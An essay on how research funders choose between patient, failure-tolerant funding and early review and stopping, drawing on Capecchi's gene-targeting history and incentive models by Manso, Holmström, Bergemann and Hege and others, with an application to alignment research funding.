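# Failure tolerance and long review horizons as drivers of breakthrough research

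## Patient funding and early stopping as two ways to pay for uncertain research

Research funders have to decide how long to wait before judging work whose outcome nobody knows in advance. A patient funder commits money for years and keeps paying despite early disappointments. A funder that stops early starts many projects, reviews each after a short time and drops most of them. Either policy could yield more breakthroughs for the same money. A patient funder keeps supporting good ideas that look bad for their first few years, while one that stops early can move money from bad ideas to new ones. Funders face this choice in medicine and in corporate laboratories. They also face it in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, where some lines of work may need years before anyone can tell whether they were worth pursuing.

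Advocates of patient funding often cite Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 for a grant to cover three projects. The reviewers liked two, both unrelated to the idea that made him famous. The third proposed that idea, gene targeting, which changes one chosen gene in a living mammalian cell by inserting DNA that carries an altered copy and letting the cell's own machinery swap the copy in. Capecchi recalls in *Gene Targeting* that the reviewers thought the inserted DNA had only a very small chance of ever finding its matching sequence in the genome, and that they advised him to drop the project.

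He put almost all his effort into it instead. "It was a big gamble," he later wrote in an exchange of letters in Science (2008). Without strong data within four years, he wrote, "our NIH funding would have come to an abrupt end". By 1984 he had the data, from cultured cells, and the reviewers of his renewal application began their critique, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He produced the first mice with targeted mutations in 1989 and shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies (HHMI, 2007).

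The NIH funded Capecchi despite its reviewers' doubts about gene targeting, but many retellings say it refused him outright. The University of Utah's magazine Continuum gives that impression, as did the news report that prompted the exchange in Science. Jeremy Berg, who directed the NIH institute that had paid for the work, wrote in to correct the report. He said the institute had funded the 1980 application for five years, with a starting budget 19% above the previous year's, and NIH rules had left Capecchi free to move money between projects. Capecchi called this misleading, because the reviewers had worsened his score from 1.00 to 1.39 (lower is better) over gene targeting and he had read their message as an instruction. But he did not dispute the funding, and he said he had always taken care not to claim that the NIH turned down the whole grant. NIH (2007) had already pointed out that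 the agency had supported Capecchi since 1968 and Smithies since 1973.

### Why one success proves little

Capecchi's story is weak evidence because people chose it for its good ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 scientists in 1980 ignored similar advice and 199 of them lost their grants with nothing to show. People would still tell Capecchi's story, even though reviewers who rejected all 200 would have been right 199 times. The gamble might still have been worth taking if the single success was valuable enough. To judge that, a funder needs to know how many projects failed and how much they cost, which can't be learned from one success.

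*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens its comparison of two American research funders with Capecchi's story, then warns that the story may be atypical if incentives matter. The threat did not deter Capecchi, so a more lenient policy would mostly help the scientists who took the advice and went back to safe work, and nobody tells stories about them. The economics writer Tim Harford similarly argues that a funding system should not require its geniuses to be stubborn. I think this is the better reading of the case, but it is a reason to look for deterred scientists, not proof that there were many.

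Capecchi also claimed that, had he failed, "we would not be talking about gene targeting today", which looks too strong. Smithies (2018) describes reaching the same goal independently in May 1985, three years and one month after he had the idea. If the NIH had stopped funding Capecchi in 1984, gene targeting would probably still have arrived within a year or two. A funder assessing what a risky grant bought should count the time saved and whatever the competition between the two laboratories added, not the whole value of the technique.

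### Terms, and four features that come bundled

Failure tolerance is a funder's commitment not to cut pay or support because early results are poor. The obvious drawback, which Harford himself raises, is that this commitment may pay for too many expensive failures or let researchers relax. The review horizon is the time between the start of funding and the first review that can end it. The early-kill model combines a short horizon with a severe review, so the funder pays for many projects briefly and stops most of them early.

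The timing of a review can determine what evidence the reviewer sees. Smithies ran his first real test in June 1983, and none of the 288 bacteriophages he grew to look for the altered gene contained it. He and his collaborators then went almost a year without success. A reviewer who visited in the spring of 1984, about two years into the project, would have found a detection method that worked on test DNA but no sign that targeting happened in cells. Smithies got his first positive result that August but did not trust it, because it could have been contamination. Capecchi's early work looked more promising to him. He had designed his experiments to detect very rare events, and he said in the University of Utah profile *Mario Capecchi, Ph.D* that once he could see a signal, he could improve it: "We weren't waffling around in the dark." Even with a short horizon, an expert reviewer might have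 continued his funding because of such signals.

Colleagues and employers can shorten a scientist's horizon even when the funder has set a long one. In *The Making of a Scientist II*, Capecchi says he left Harvard for Utah in 1973 partly because Harvard had too often become "a bastion of short-term gratification". In the University of Utah profile, he says colleagues in Boston chose questions they knew they could answer in six months, while Utah let him work on problems that might take ten years.

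People who praise patient funding usually mean a combination of four things: long terms, a lenient first review, freedom to change project, and more money. A grant can offer some of these without the others, as Capecchi's did. The usual example of all four together is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that employs scientists, called HHMI investigators, on renewable multi-year appointments and funds the person rather than a project. Capecchi was an HHMI investigator by the time of his prize, but NIH money funded his gamble in 1980. The comparison below relies on the two letters in Science for his grant and on Azoulay and colleagues for an HHMI appointment.

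| Feature | Capecchi's 1980 NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Long term | Five years; he reckoned on four to show data | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| Lenient first review | No; he expected failure to end his funding | Yes |
| Freedom to change project | Yes in practice, against the reviewers' advice | Yes, by design |
| More money | 19% above the previous year | Larger budgets than comparable NIH-funded scientists had |

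Capecchi had time, freedom and a bigger budget, but no failure tolerance from his funder. His case could be used to argue for hard deadlines as easily as for patience, since he had four years to produce evidence and did so. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators published top papers at a much higher rate than similar NIH-funded scientists. But HHMI differs from the NIH in all four respects, so the gap alone doesn't show which difference a funder should copy.

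The distinction matters because the four features work differently. A long term gives slow experiments time to finish. A lenient first review removes the fear that makes scientists choose safe experiments. More money pays for more attempts under any rules. Freedom to change project is a form of early stopping in which the scientist decides when to stop. An HHMI investigator, for example, can abandon a dead end within weeks without putting the appointment at risk. Patience and early stopping are therefore compatible, because a funder can be very patient with scientists who end their own projects quickly.

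### How researchers count breakthroughs

Comparing funding policies requires counting breakthroughs, but no direct measure of them exists. The usual substitute is the number of top 1% papers, meaning those among the most cited 1% of papers published in their field in the same year. Papers are compared within a year because older ones have had longer to collect citations. Azoulay and colleagues calculated citation thresholds for the life sciences using counts from early 2008. To be in the top 5%, a paper from 1980 needed at least 98 citations, one from 1990 needed 94, and one from 2000 needed 57. They excluded review articles, which attract many citations without being original.

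Ranking papers against others from the same year corrects for age on average, but it can still undervalue a paper that draws little notice for its first 15 years or so and a great deal afterwards. A patient funder might be hoping for that sort of paper. One paper in a hundred lands in the top 1% every year, however much the field progresses, so the count can be used to compare scientists with their peers but not to test whether a policy adopted everywhere would speed up the whole field. Top 1% papers are also more common than the word "breakthrough" suggests. The 393 early-career prize winners in Azoulay and colleagues' comparison group had published an average of about eight each over their careers, while about 0.3% of the group had won a Nobel Prize.

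Studies of companies mostly count patents, often weighting each by how many later patents cite it. A patent at least indicates that a firm thought an invention worth the legal fees. But firms keep some of their best inventions secret, they file some patents mainly to obstruct rivals, and some industries patent much more than others. Much basic science never becomes a patent, and nobody can patent a theorem as such.

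Prizes come closest to measuring what people mean by a breakthrough, but they are too rare and come too late to guide a funder. Capecchi's prize came 27 years after his application. Prizes also depend on who votes. Azoulay and colleagues recorded which scientists were elected to the US National Academy of Sciences but put little weight on it, partly because existing members elect new ones and many existing members are HHMI investigators.

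All three measures capture failure poorly. A project that fails often leaves no paper behind, so researchers who want to count failures have to count papers that hardly anyone cited. When a funder stops a project early, there isn't even a rarely cited paper to count, and nobody finds out whether the project would have worked in its fifth year. A funder can therefore keep stopping projects that would have succeeded for decades without any sign of the mistake in its own records.

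### Alignment research and the value of waiting

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it is empirical, with researchers running experiments on existing models. They might train a language model to have a hidden bad habit, then test whether a given method can detect it. Such an experiment can give a usable answer in weeks or months, and a reviewer can judge a good deal after a year. Other work is theoretical. A researcher might try to prove under what conditions an AI system that pursues a goal would let its operators switch it off. Colleagues can check such a proof quickly, but it may take years to find out whether its assumptions describe any real system, particularly if the theory concerns systems more capable than those available for testing. Theorists often organise their work into agendas, which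 are research programmes of several years built on one view of the problem. An agenda can steadily produce correct theorems and still turn out to be irrelevant. Publication and citation counts also fit the field badly, since a fair amount of alignment research appears in online posts and company reports rather than in the journals that citation databases cover best.

How long a funder should wait depends on which of the two kinds of work it is funding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a funder can pay for 120 project-years, and a project needs six years to reach a breakthrough, if it reaches one at all. The funder can back 20 projects for the full six years. For the same cost, it can start 60, review them after one year, and fund the 12 that look best for the remaining five. Let *p* be the chance that a project would produce a breakthrough if it ran its full term, and let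 *s* be the share of those future breakthroughs that survive the one-year review. The first plan yields 20*p* breakthroughs on average and the second yields 60*ps*, so stopping early yields more whenever *s* is above one third.

That standard is not very demanding. Choosing 12 of 60 projects by lottery would save one future breakthrough in five, which is worse than waiting, but a review only moderately better than a lottery would beat waiting. Reviewers may well meet the standard for experiments on existing models, where a year's results help predict the next five years. For a theoretical agenda they may do little better than the lottery, in which case the patient funder would get better results.

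The calculation so far assumes that researchers propose the same projects under either policy, an assumption Capecchi's admirers would reject. If people who face a one-year review choose safer work, and their chance of a breakthrough falls by half, early stopping breaks even only if the review spares at least two thirds of the projects that would lead to breakthroughs. If their chance falls by more than two thirds, early stopping produces fewer breakthroughs than patient funding even if the review makes no mistakes. A funder choosing between the two policies therefore needs to estimate how well an early review can predict breakthroughs and how much the prospect of a review changes what people attempt.

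## Incentive theory on why punishing early failure deters exploration

How much an upcoming review changes what people attempt depends on what they stand to gain or lose from it. The economist Gustavo Manso analyzed this in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), using a small mathematical model that later theorists still compare with their own. It is a principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent whose choices the principal cannot see. Manso mostly had shareholders and managers in mind, but a funder and a researcher fit the same roles.

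In many earlier models of this kind, the problem was how to stop the agent from slacking, and the solution was to pay for results. Manso's agent must also choose between a safe way of working and an untested one, and paying for results can lead her to choose the safe one.

### Two periods and three choices

The researcher works for two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period she can use a known method, whose chance of success everyone knows, or a new method, whose chance nobody knows. She can also shirk, which takes no effort and has the lowest chance of success. Exploitation means using the known method in both periods. Exploration means trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds and going back to the known method if it fails. The new method's expected chance of success starts out lower than the known method's, but a single success raises it above the known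 method's.

The funder sees the researcher's results but not her choices, so it can base her wages only on results. It can also take their order into account, paying a different amount for a success that follows a failure than for one that follows a success. It cannot fine her. The funder looks for the cheapest set of wages that makes her prefer the plan it wants to every alternative, including plans that involve shirking.

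Suppose, as an invented example, that a known method succeeds with probability 0.5. A new method has a 0.5 probability of being sound. If it is sound, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise it never succeeds, so its chance of success in the first period is 0.4. One success shows that the new method is sound and raises its chance of success to 0.8. After a failure, the probability that it is sound drops to one sixth and its chance of success falls to about 0.13, so it is sensible to return to the known method.

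Using the known method for two periods yields 1.00 successes on average. Exploring yields 1.02, with 0.40 in the first period and 0.62 in the second. Of that 0.62, 0.32 comes from cases where the new method worked and 0.30 from cases where the researcher went back to the known one. Exploring therefore produces 0.10 fewer successes than the known method in the first period and 0.12 more in the second.

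With more periods, the researcher takes that first loss only once and collects the gain in every later period. If she tries the new method once and then settles on whichever method looks better, the gain from exploring over *T* periods is 0.12*T* − 0.22. That is a loss of 0.10 for one period, a gain of 0.14 for three and a gain of 0.98 for ten. From twelve periods on, a second try after a first failure is also worthwhile, so the formula understates the gain.

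### What the funder has to pay

Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that either method takes effort the researcher minds as much as losing 0.03 in wages per period, and that shirking succeeds with probability 0.2. The funder first offers a bonus of 0.10 for every success in either period. Exploring earns her 0.102 on average and playing safe earns her 0.100, for the same effort, so she slightly prefers to explore. Payment by results does not deter exploration here, because she shares in the gains from whatever she discovers.

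If a failure in the first period ends her funding, she loses the second period in 60% of cases if she explores and in 50% if she plays safe. Her earnings, after subtracting the cost of effort, fall from 0.042 for exploring and 0.040 for playing safe to 0.030 for either, so exploring no longer has an advantage. If she also loses a laboratory or her reputation when the funding ends, she will play safe.

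Neither arrangement is the cheapest way to get what the funder wants. If the funder wants exploitation, Manso's formulas give a wage of 0.12 for a success in the first period and 0.10 for a success in the second. The extra 0.02 serves only to stop the researcher from exploring. A funder that adds a premium for early success therefore discourages exploration, even if it doesn't mean to.

If the funder wants exploration, it should pay nothing for a first success, about 0.18 for a success that follows a success, and 0.10 for a success that follows a failure. An immediate reward for early success would favour the known method, which is more likely to succeed early. Waiting also gives the funder better evidence. A researcher whose new method worked has a 0.8 chance of succeeding again, while one who succeeded by playing safe has a 0.5 chance, so the 0.18 is worth about 0.145 to the first and 0.09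 to the second. The 0.10 keeps a researcher who failed working in the second period, because it raises her expected wages by exactly the 0.03 that the effort costs her.

| Results in the two periods | Total wages that get exploitation | Total wages that get exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Success, then failure | 0.12 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 0.10 | 0.10 |
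| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost to the funder | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Exploration is the cheaper plan in this example, but it would not be if the new method took much more effort. The failure tolerance in the right-hand column is also modest. A researcher who fails first gets nothing for it and later earns less, on average, than one whose new method worked. The funder tolerates her failure by keeping her on at a wage that makes further work worthwhile, and by giving nobody a bonus for early success.

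### When failure itself should earn money

Manso also found that the funder should sometimes pay for failure directly, depending on whether failure or repeated success is better evidence that the researcher explored. The strength of each as evidence is its chance if she explores divided by its chance if she plays safe. In the example, a first failure has a chance of 0.6 if she explores and 0.5 if she plays safe, a ratio of 1.20. Two successes in a row have chances of 0.32 and 0.25, a ratio of 1.28, so they are the stronger evidence and the funder should reward them. Manso calls exploration moderate in this case and radical when failure is the stronger evidence.

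Radical exploration justifies paying for early failure only if the researcher would choose the known method under a contract that did no more than stop her shirking. That is more likely the more effort the new method takes compared with the known one, but with the success rates in Manso's own illustration, the funder should pay for failure even if both methods take the same effort. In a second invented case, the known method succeeds with probability 0.7 and takes effort worth 0.03. The new method takes effort worth 0.06 and is sound with probability 0.6, in which case it always succeeds. Shirking still succeeds with probability 0.2. Compared with the known method, the new one makes a first failure 1.33 times as likely and two successes 1.22 times as likely, so the exploration is radical. The cheapest contract that induces it pays about 0.11 for a first failure, 0.30 for two successes and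 a further 0.06 for a success after a failure. A researcher who fails twice therefore gets 0.11, while one who succeeds and then fails gets nothing. Paying for failure also makes shirking more attractive, so the funder has to raise the reward for two successes as well.

Manso's best-known result, that a funder may do best to pay for early failure, applies less widely than it sounds. Over two periods, his conditions for exploration to be radical and for it to raise output can both hold only if the known method succeeds more than half the time. His own illustration does not meet that requirement, because the known method succeeds exactly half the time. The new method's success rate starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a success, so exploring yields 0.86 successes on average, against 1.00 for using the known method throughout. A funder would want that plan only for benefits that arrive after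 the contract ends or go to other people. Science funders do care about such benefits, so the result may still apply to them, but the argument for keeping a researcher on after a failure covers many more cases.

### Promises, feedback and the threat of stopping

The exploration contract depends on a promise about the second period that the funder will be tempted to break. If the funder in the first example sets wages one period at a time, it will infer from a first success that the new method is sound. It then needs to offer only 0.05 for another success, because a researcher with a sound method is very likely to earn it. The researcher can foresee that her second period will be worth 0.01 to her after a success and 0.02 after a failure, whichever method she used, so she no longer gains anything from discovering a better method.

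No first-period wage can fix this. If a first success leaves the researcher better off than a first failure, she does better with the known method than the new one, because it takes the same effort and succeeds more often. If it doesn't, she does at least as well by shirking. A series of short contracts can still motivate exploitation, because the contract for exploitation pays the same 0.10 for a second-period success whatever happened in the first period.

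Manso suggests that tenure gives researchers a credible promise to tolerate early failure, and that a firm's reputation can do the same for employees. Employees may not believe an informal promise. He retells a business-school case about Bank of America, which set up a team to test new services in 25 branches and gave it a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted," its leader explained. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how people can keep playing safe after their managers have told them not to.

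A patient funder could still review work early and often without discouraging exploration, as long as it uses the reviews to inform the researcher and not to threaten her. Suppose only the funder can tell whether the first period went well, as may happen when an investor knows the market better than the inventor. If the funder wants exploration, it must tell the researcher the result, because she needs it to decide whether to go back to the known method. It should say nothing if it wants exploitation, since she will repeat the known method whatever the result. In the first example, a researcher who never learned the result and used the new method throughout would average 0.80 successes instead of 1.02.

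Whether the funder should also be ready to stop her is less clear than the popular version of the theory suggests. In the first example, keeping a researcher working after a failure costs the funder 0.05 in expected wages. If only the period after the failure mattered, the funder should keep her when her further work is worth at least 0.05 more than the best alternative, such as hiring a replacement. But the prospect of being stopped can also make her more or less likely to explore in the first period.

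When both methods take the same effort, the main danger in this example is that she shirks. A threat to stop her after a failure makes shirking less attractive, so the funder can cut the reward for two successes from about 0.18 to 0.16. Given that saving, the funder does best to stop her after a failure unless her further work is worth at least 0.06. This means it will sometimes let go of people it would prefer to keep at that point.

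If the new method takes twice as much effort, 0.06, and successes are valuable enough that the funder still wants exploration, the main danger is that the researcher plays safe. The threat of dismissal makes playing safe more attractive, and to offset it the funder would have to raise the reward for two successes from about 0.53 to 0.56. The funder therefore does better to keep her whenever her further work is worth more than about 0.035, even though that is less than her wages. The switch comes when the new method takes about 1.55 times as much effort as the known one.

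Manso proves the general version of this as Corollary 1. A funder's best policy can be to stop projects too readily if it mainly fears shirking, or to continue them too long if it mainly fears that researchers will choose safe projects. His abstract lists job security among the things "essential to motivate innovation", which is a stronger claim than the corollary supports. Job security helps with researchers who would otherwise choose safe projects, but it makes exploration more expensive to induce in those who would otherwise coast. The model can't be used to determine which kind of researcher a funder has, and Manso leaves that to empirical work.

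### Holmström's argument from noisy measurement

Two decades earlier, in *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), the economist Bengt Holmström had reached a similar recommendation by a different argument. In his model, the researcher chooses only how hard to work. Output equals her effort plus luck, and the funder cannot tell the two apart. Tying her pay closely to output makes her work harder but also exposes her to luck, and she dislikes risk. The best compromise gives her a share of the output equal to 1/(1 + *rkv*), where *r* measures her dislike of risk, *k* how quickly extra effort becomes painful to her, and *v* how widely luck varies.

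To illustrate again with invented numbers, if *r* and *k* are both 1, the share should be 0.80 for a routine project with *v* = 0.25 and 0.20 for an erratic one with *v* = 4. Holmström argued that innovation projects are of the erratic kind, describing them as risky, hard to predict, long and divided into stages, dependent on human effort, and difficult to compare with one another. Innovators' pay should therefore depend only weakly on results, so that failure reduces it only slightly.

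His second conclusion, which admirers of patient funding quote less often, was that funders who weaken rewards for output should monitor researchers more closely, because weak rewards reduce effort. Without monitoring, he warned, tolerance of failure lets researchers slacken. He thought venture capitalists could monitor well because they specialise in judging innovations and have their own money at stake. Large organisations monitor badly. Their managers can trade favourable reports for favours, so the organisations restrict managers' discretion and rely on rules and easily checked measures, which suit routine work.

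Holmström also argued against giving one person both predictable and unpredictable projects, because the unpredictable ones force the funder to weaken that person's incentives on everything. The funder does better to give one person the predictable projects with strong rewards and another the unpredictable ones with weak rewards. This gives funders a reason to run a separate programme for risky research, with its own rules, instead of asking every grant holder to take a few more risks.

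The two theories differ over what a failure means. In Holmström's model, a failure is partly bad luck and teaches nobody which method to use. *Incentives for Innovation*, a review of this literature by Ederer and Manso, points out that this leaves out experimentation and learning. A delayed reward would not make Holmström's researcher explore more, because she has nothing to explore, and the order of her good and bad results is irrelevant. Manso's theory does not assume that the researcher dislikes risk, and his researcher responds to strong rewards provided they come late. A funder that follows Holmström will move towards a steady salary with close supervision, and one that follows Manso will promise a large reward for eventual success. Ederer and Manso later compared a fixed wage with a delayed reward in a laboratory experiment.

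### Only success or failure

Real research has more than two possible outcomes, and Manso concedes that this could change his results. If the new method could produce a spectacular success in the first period, a funder might do well to reward it immediately, because the known method could never have produced it. He argues, however, that such successes are too rare to rely on, and that a risk-averse researcher would also need some protection against failure. This argument is reasonable for a firm that wants a better product but weaker for a funder seeking breakthroughs, since the purpose of the grant is to produce those rare successes.

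In Gross and Bergstrom's model (*Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, 2024), the value of a result varies continuously, and a scientist chooses both how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but its publishable results are more valuable on average. The scientific community takes the funder's role, rewarding results with jobs and prestige, but it cannot observe effort or risk. Since failure can result from either risk-taking or laziness, rewards that discourage laziness also discourage risk-taking.

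Their remedy for excessive caution differs from Manso's. A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could reward major discoveries so richly that scientists took more risk. Those scientists would be worse off because their livelihoods would depend more on luck, so a community that sets its own rewards will not choose that system. An outside funder might choose it, and therefore has some reason not to copy academic norms about what counts as a good record.

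The model does not refute Manso's case for tolerance, because its assumptions largely exclude it. Each scientist attempts only one study, so no one can apply the lessons of a first failure to a second attempt. The community also cannot reward a failed project more than a modest published result, which rules out Manso's payments for failure.

### Known odds

In Manso's model, the funder knows the chance that the new method is sound, how often a sound method succeeds, and how much effort each choice takes. Modest errors in these numbers can make the wrong plan look best. In the first example, exploring beats playing safe over two periods only if the new method has at least a 0.48 probability of being sound. A funder that assumes 0.50 when the truth is 0.45 would be paying for a plan that lowers output. Over ten periods, the required probability falls to about 0.17. The funder can know the odds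 less precisely when the researcher has longer to use what she finds, so there is a case for long horizons even if nobody fears failure.

The problem is harder when nobody knows how difficult the task is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can keep inventing new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. Even a valid approach takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard, so a run of failures could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem needs more time. If the difficulty is known, the researcher never returns to an approach she has abandoned, but if it isn't, her best plan alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. A review that permanently closes a line of work after one failure would prevent her from returning to it.

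Wu also finds a reason to reward early success, contrary to Manso's advice. In his model, the researcher bears the cost of thinking up new approaches but gets only part of the value of a solution, so she spends too long on each approach and tries too few. Each new approach improves the chance of success in every later period, so it is more valuable the earlier she finds it. If everyone knows how hard the problem is, a funder that can commit to its terms in advance should promise her a larger share for an early solution than for a late one.

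Uncertainty about difficulty has the opposite effect. As failures mount, the funder and the researcher both grow more pessimistic, and the funder may need to offer more to keep her trying new approaches. The amount offered can therefore rise and fall over time, and in some cases the resulting contract tolerates early failure.

The disagreement arises because the two researchers have different alternatives to exploring. Manso's researcher can fall back on a known method that produces early successes, so a reward for early success tempts her away from trying a new one. Wu's researcher has no known method and no wish to shirk, so her only alternative to trying a new approach is to keep working on the ones she already has. A funder who offers a bonus for early results is therefore likely to get safe work in a field where applicants can quickly produce respectable results by safe means. If nobody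 knows a method that works, the same bonus may simply speed up the search.

### Researchers moved by pay

Both theories assume that the researcher responds to rewards and that the funder cannot see what she does. Grant reviewers see some of it, because they read proposals and progress reports. Manso says a funder that sees the researcher's choices imperfectly should reward both the choices and the results, and can ignore the results only if it sees the choices perfectly. A reviewer who can recognise a serious attempt at something new therefore has less need for elaborate pay schemes.

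Salary is probably not the main motive for most scientists. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* reports that they respond to the race to be first, reputation, outside demand for their results and curiosity, and to a lesser extent to prizes, honours and pay. The model can account for most of these motives if "wages" include recognition and the chance to keep working. Curiosity also makes the new method feel like less effort. In the first example, lowering the researcher's effort cost for that method from 0.03 to 0.025 would be enough for period-by-period contracts to induce exploration. Very curious researchers may therefore need less protection than the theory's usual examples suggest.

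There is some evidence that the wish for recognition encourages scientists to take risks. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of published biomedical and chemical research, found that scientists pass up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, but still take more risk than they would if they only wanted to maximise their citations. Winners of 137 prizes used rare and risky strategies more often than other authors did. This comparison has the same weakness as Capecchi's story, since it leaves out people who took similar risks and won nothing.

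Pay and prestige could also shape research without influencing anyone's decisions. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes simulations of a scientific community over 1,000 rounds, in which laboratories that earn more credit spread their way of working. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, laboratories that pursue them earn less credit, and cautious science can take over. Raising the payoff for risky successes made risk-taking more likely to spread. On this account, a funder that protects its researchers' salaries after a failure will change little if their laboratories still lose the credit they need to train successors.

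## The theory of stopping and the price of tolerating failure

Most of the models above concern how a funder should treat a single researcher. A funder with a fixed budget and a queue of applicants also has to consider the new projects it gives up by continuing a failing one. That loss is greatest when most projects are worthless, a few are extremely valuable, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes new technology ventures this way and argues that investors can learn a venture's potential only by paying for it in steps. If research agendas are like these ventures, a funder that never stops any of them spends most of its money on agendas that will produce nothing valuable.

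### What a one-year review is worth

Suppose a funder can pay for 60 project-years, each research agenda takes five years, and one agenda in ten will produce a breakthrough if it runs its full term. The funder can then support 12 agendas to the end, which yields 1.2 breakthroughs on average.

The funder could instead review every agenda after one year and pay for the other four years only if the agenda passes. Say the review passes 80% of sound agendas and 20% of unsound ones. Out of every 100 agendas, 8 sound and 18 unsound ones pass, so the average agenda uses 1 + 0.26 × 4 = 2.04 project-years of funding. The budget covers about 29 agendas and yields about 2.35 breakthroughs. The funder drops one sound agenda in five but still gets almost twice as many breakthroughs, because it doesn't pay for the last four years of most unsound ones.

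A less accurate review reverses the result. If it passes only 30% of sound agendas and still passes 20% of unsound ones, early stopping yields about 0.98 breakthroughs, fewer than patience does. The two policies yield the same number when the review passes about 37% of sound agendas.

| Sound agendas passed | Unsound agendas passed | Agendas started | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 12 | 1.20 |
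| 80% | 20% | 29 | 2.35 |
| 37% | 20% | 32 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 20% | 33 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 60% | 17 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 74% | 15 | 1.20 |

The last two rows show that wrongly passing an agenda does much less harm than wrongly stopping one. A review that passes 80% of sound agendas can also pass almost three quarters of the unsound ones before patience yields as much as early stopping. In general, early stopping yields more than patience when *h* > 0.2 + 0.8*m*, where *h* is the share of sound agendas that pass and *m* is the share of all agendas that pass. Even a funder with little faith in its own judgment can gain by stopping only the clearest failures, as in the fifth row.

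### Doing the doubtful part first

How much a reviewer can learn after a year depends on what the researcher did in that year. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) advises researchers to begin with the part of a project that is most informative per unit of time, rather than the easiest part. This favours parts that are quick to try and likely to fail.

A hypothetical research agenda needs two results: a routine one that takes two years and has a 90% chance of success, and a doubtful one that takes one year and has a 40% chance. A researcher who gives up at the first failure spends 2.9 years on average if they start with the routine part and 1.8 if they start with the doubtful part. The chance of getting both results is 36% in either order. One of Steinhardt's measures, the failure rate, is ln(1/*p*)/*t* for a part with success probability *p* and duration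 *t*. It is 0.92 a year for the doubtful part and 0.05 for the routine one. Nobody knows such probabilities well in practice, but the reasoning holds for any rough ranking of the parts. Steinhardt's evidence for the method is his own increase in output.

The order matters even more to a funder that reviews early. If the researcher began with the doubtful part, a reviewer after one year will find in 60% of cases that the agenda has already failed. If she began with the routine part, the reviewer will find half of a routine job, which is almost no evidence of whether the agenda will work. But a severe review encourages her to begin with the routine part, so that she has respectable progress to show. Freedom to change projects, which HHMI investigators have, would remove that temptation.

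Steinhardt also warns researchers not to read too much into a failure. A failed experiment usually tests only one of what might be hundreds of ways to carry out an approach, so he wants to know why it failed before he rules anything out. A reviewer makes this mistake by closing an entire agenda because its first experiment did not work.

### When success is the only evidence

Some agendas offer no early test, so the funder has to judge them by how long they have gone without success. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, model this case and give the example of research foundations deciding whether to renew grants. A project is either good or worthless. In each period of funding, a good project succeeds with probability λ. After a period without success, the probability that the project is good falls from α to α(1 − λ)/(1 − αλ). The funder should stop once the expected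 payoff from one more period no longer covers the cost.

Suppose a project has a 0.5 probability of being good. A good project has a 0.2 chance of succeeding each year, and success is worth 50 times a year's funding. The project is worth continuing as long as the probability that it is good is at least 0.1, which means funding it for up to ten years without a success. One year without success lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.44, so a one-year review based solely on whether there had been a breakthrough would be nearly useless. An early-kill model needs a signal that arrives long before success. In the review example, a pass raises the probability that an agenda is sound from 10% to 31%, and a fail lowers it to under 3%.

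Bergemann and Hege then give the researcher control of the money. She can spend it on the project or divert it to her own purposes, and success would end the funding, so she may prefer to prolong the search. To keep her working on the project, the funder has to leave her a large enough share of the eventual payoff. As success becomes less likely, the expected payoff becomes too small to cover both that share and the funder's costs. Funding must therefore end by the time the probability of success has fallen to twice the level at which stopping would be efficient. In the example, the cutoff is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the project gets at most seven years of funding instead of ten.

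In the published version of *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) conclude that funding stops too early whether or not the funder can observe how the researcher uses the money. The result depends on diverted money being worth nothing to the funder, which overstates the loss when a scientist quietly spends a grant on a different good idea. Still, it is a reason not to assume that funders left to themselves always keep funding projects for too long.

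### Threats that funders don't carry out

Other economists have explained why funders do keep supporting projects for too long. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state enterprises under socialism ran up losses freely because they expected the government to cover them, and he called this a soft budget constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explain how this problem can arise even when the funder cares only about profit.

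Their bank lends to two kinds of applicant and can't tell them apart at first. To illustrate with invented numbers, a good project costs 1, takes one year and returns 1.3. A poor project takes two years, costs 1 each year and returns 1.4 at the end. The bank would never knowingly start a poor project, because it loses 0.6 overall. But once the first year's money is spent, another 1 will bring in 1.4, so continuing is the bank's best choice rather than a case of throwing good money after bad. People with poor projects can foresee this, so they apply. They wouldn't if they expected the bank to stop funding them after a year.

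Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is a lender with too little money to continue a poor project alone. It has to bring in a second lender, who can't observe how carefully the first has monitored the work. The first lender must give up part of the return and therefore has less reason to monitor well, which lowers the value of the unfinished project. If that value falls below 1, nobody will pay for the second year. The threat to stop is then credible, and people with poor projects don't apply. A small foundation that spends its whole budget on first grants and relies on others for renewals is in roughly this position. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, a survey, also treats the problem as a failure of commitment and covers theories that use it to explain why centralised economies innovated so little.

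This is the strongest reason for research funders to make early stopping a firm policy rather than an option, because a review that everyone expects to be lenient gives the funder information but does not improve the pool of applicants.

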